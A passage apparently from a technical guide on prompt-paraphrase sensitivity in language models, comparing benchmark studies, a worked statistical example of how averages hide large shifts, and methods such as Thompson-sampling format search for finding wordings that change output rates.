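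Rigid answer matching can't explain these shifts, but a change of meaning might. "Organism" covers microbes and plants, which have no legs or head. The two highest-scoring wordings are also the only ones that mention Earth, which may lead the model to avoid Earth-like features. A searcher could separate these explanations by testing "creature" with "a planet other than Earth" and "organism" with "an alien planet". Reply length also needs checking, because longer descriptions tend to mention more unusual features. Changing the request to ask explicitly for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth had a much larger effect than any of the rewordings, raising the average to 9.33.

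In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewording prompts produced no reliable shift in how often models chose to deal with a person or animal first when an object faced more damage. In one example from their test, ProtectionBench, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of 285 prompts once, and two other models checked the meaning, the constraints, the English and whether the wording had really changed. Both accepted 262 rewordings, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read.

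Across four models, the change in the share of responses that put the person or animal first ranged from −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. Real effects are still possible, because the narrowest interval ran from −6.3 to +0.3 points and the widest from −22.3 to +9.8.

The two studies also answer different questions. AlienBench follows particular rewordings of one request, so it can detect whether one of them raises the score. ProtectionBench gives every prompt its own rewording and averages the changes. If half of them raised the rate by 20 points and half lowered it by 20, the average change would still be close to zero. ProtectionBench states that its result does not show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

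### Why a small average allows a large shift

Suppose 100 prompts each produce an attribute in 50% of outputs, and each has 20 paraphrases. A paraphrase moves the rate up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. To keep the example simple, assume that we can measure every rate exactly. The same model then gives very different results depending on what a study reports:

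| What the study reports | Typical result, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average change, with one paraphrase for each of the 100 prompts | 0, give or take 1 |
| Average size of a change, ignoring direction | 8 |
| Best of 20 paraphrases of one prompt, in a chosen direction | 19 |
| Spread over 20 paraphrases of one prompt | 37 |
| Best of all 2,000 paraphrases, in a chosen direction | 34 |

The figures in these rows don't contradict one another. ProtectionBench reports something like the first row, and Sclar and colleagues report something like the fourth. A search on one prompt gives the third. The last row resembles the most striking results from Lin and colleagues, who could look for the largest effect across many products and brands.

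A search can shift a model's outputs more than the table suggests, because it can combine many small effects, as in *Model Hypnosis*, instead of drawing paraphrases at random.

### What a search can use

A small sensitivity study is a good first step in a search. The searcher writes perhaps 20 ordinary rewordings of the starting prompt, checks their meaning and samples the same number of outputs from each. The attribute rates will vary partly because of sampling, so the searcher should subtract that part:

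$$\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2 \approx \sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 - \frac{\bar p(1 - \bar p)}{n},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate and $n$ the number of outputs per wording. With 100 outputs each and rates near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 5 points. If the observed figure is 6, the wording accounts for only about 3.3. This background spread gives an early idea of how large a shift must be to stand out, before the fuller comparison with a paraphrase search described in the previous section.

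When there are many candidate prompts, generating the same number of outputs for each is wasteful. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling to test the promising ones more often. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a batch of examples, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

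With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, the estimated spread was within 1 percentage point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the evaluations were divided equally among the formats. The method also suits measuring how often outputs have an attribute, because each output either has it or doesn't. The winning format still needs to be tested on fresh samples.

Sensitivity studies also suggest which edits to try first, although mostly for one model at a time. In tests with the smallest Llama 2, the punctuation between a label and its text made a strong difference in 22% of tasks, the style of numbering in 10% and capitalisation in none. But formats that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, and Wahle and colleagues found the same for types of paraphrase. The "organism" prompt, however, raised all ten models' scores. An edit that works on many unrelated models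 is worth checking, because it may have changed the prompt's meaning.

The background spread helps a searcher decide when to stop. If the effects are roughly normal, the best of 10 random rewordings will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With a standard deviation of 4 points, those are gains of about 6, 10 and 13 points. A searcher who needs 8 points should therefore keep going after ten attempts, while one who needs 30 should stop rewording at random and either combine small effects or allow edits that change the request. These estimates will be too low if a few rewordings have unusually large effects, as some of Lin and colleagues' did. Sclar and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 formats widened the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks, so a small set is worth doubling once before giving up.
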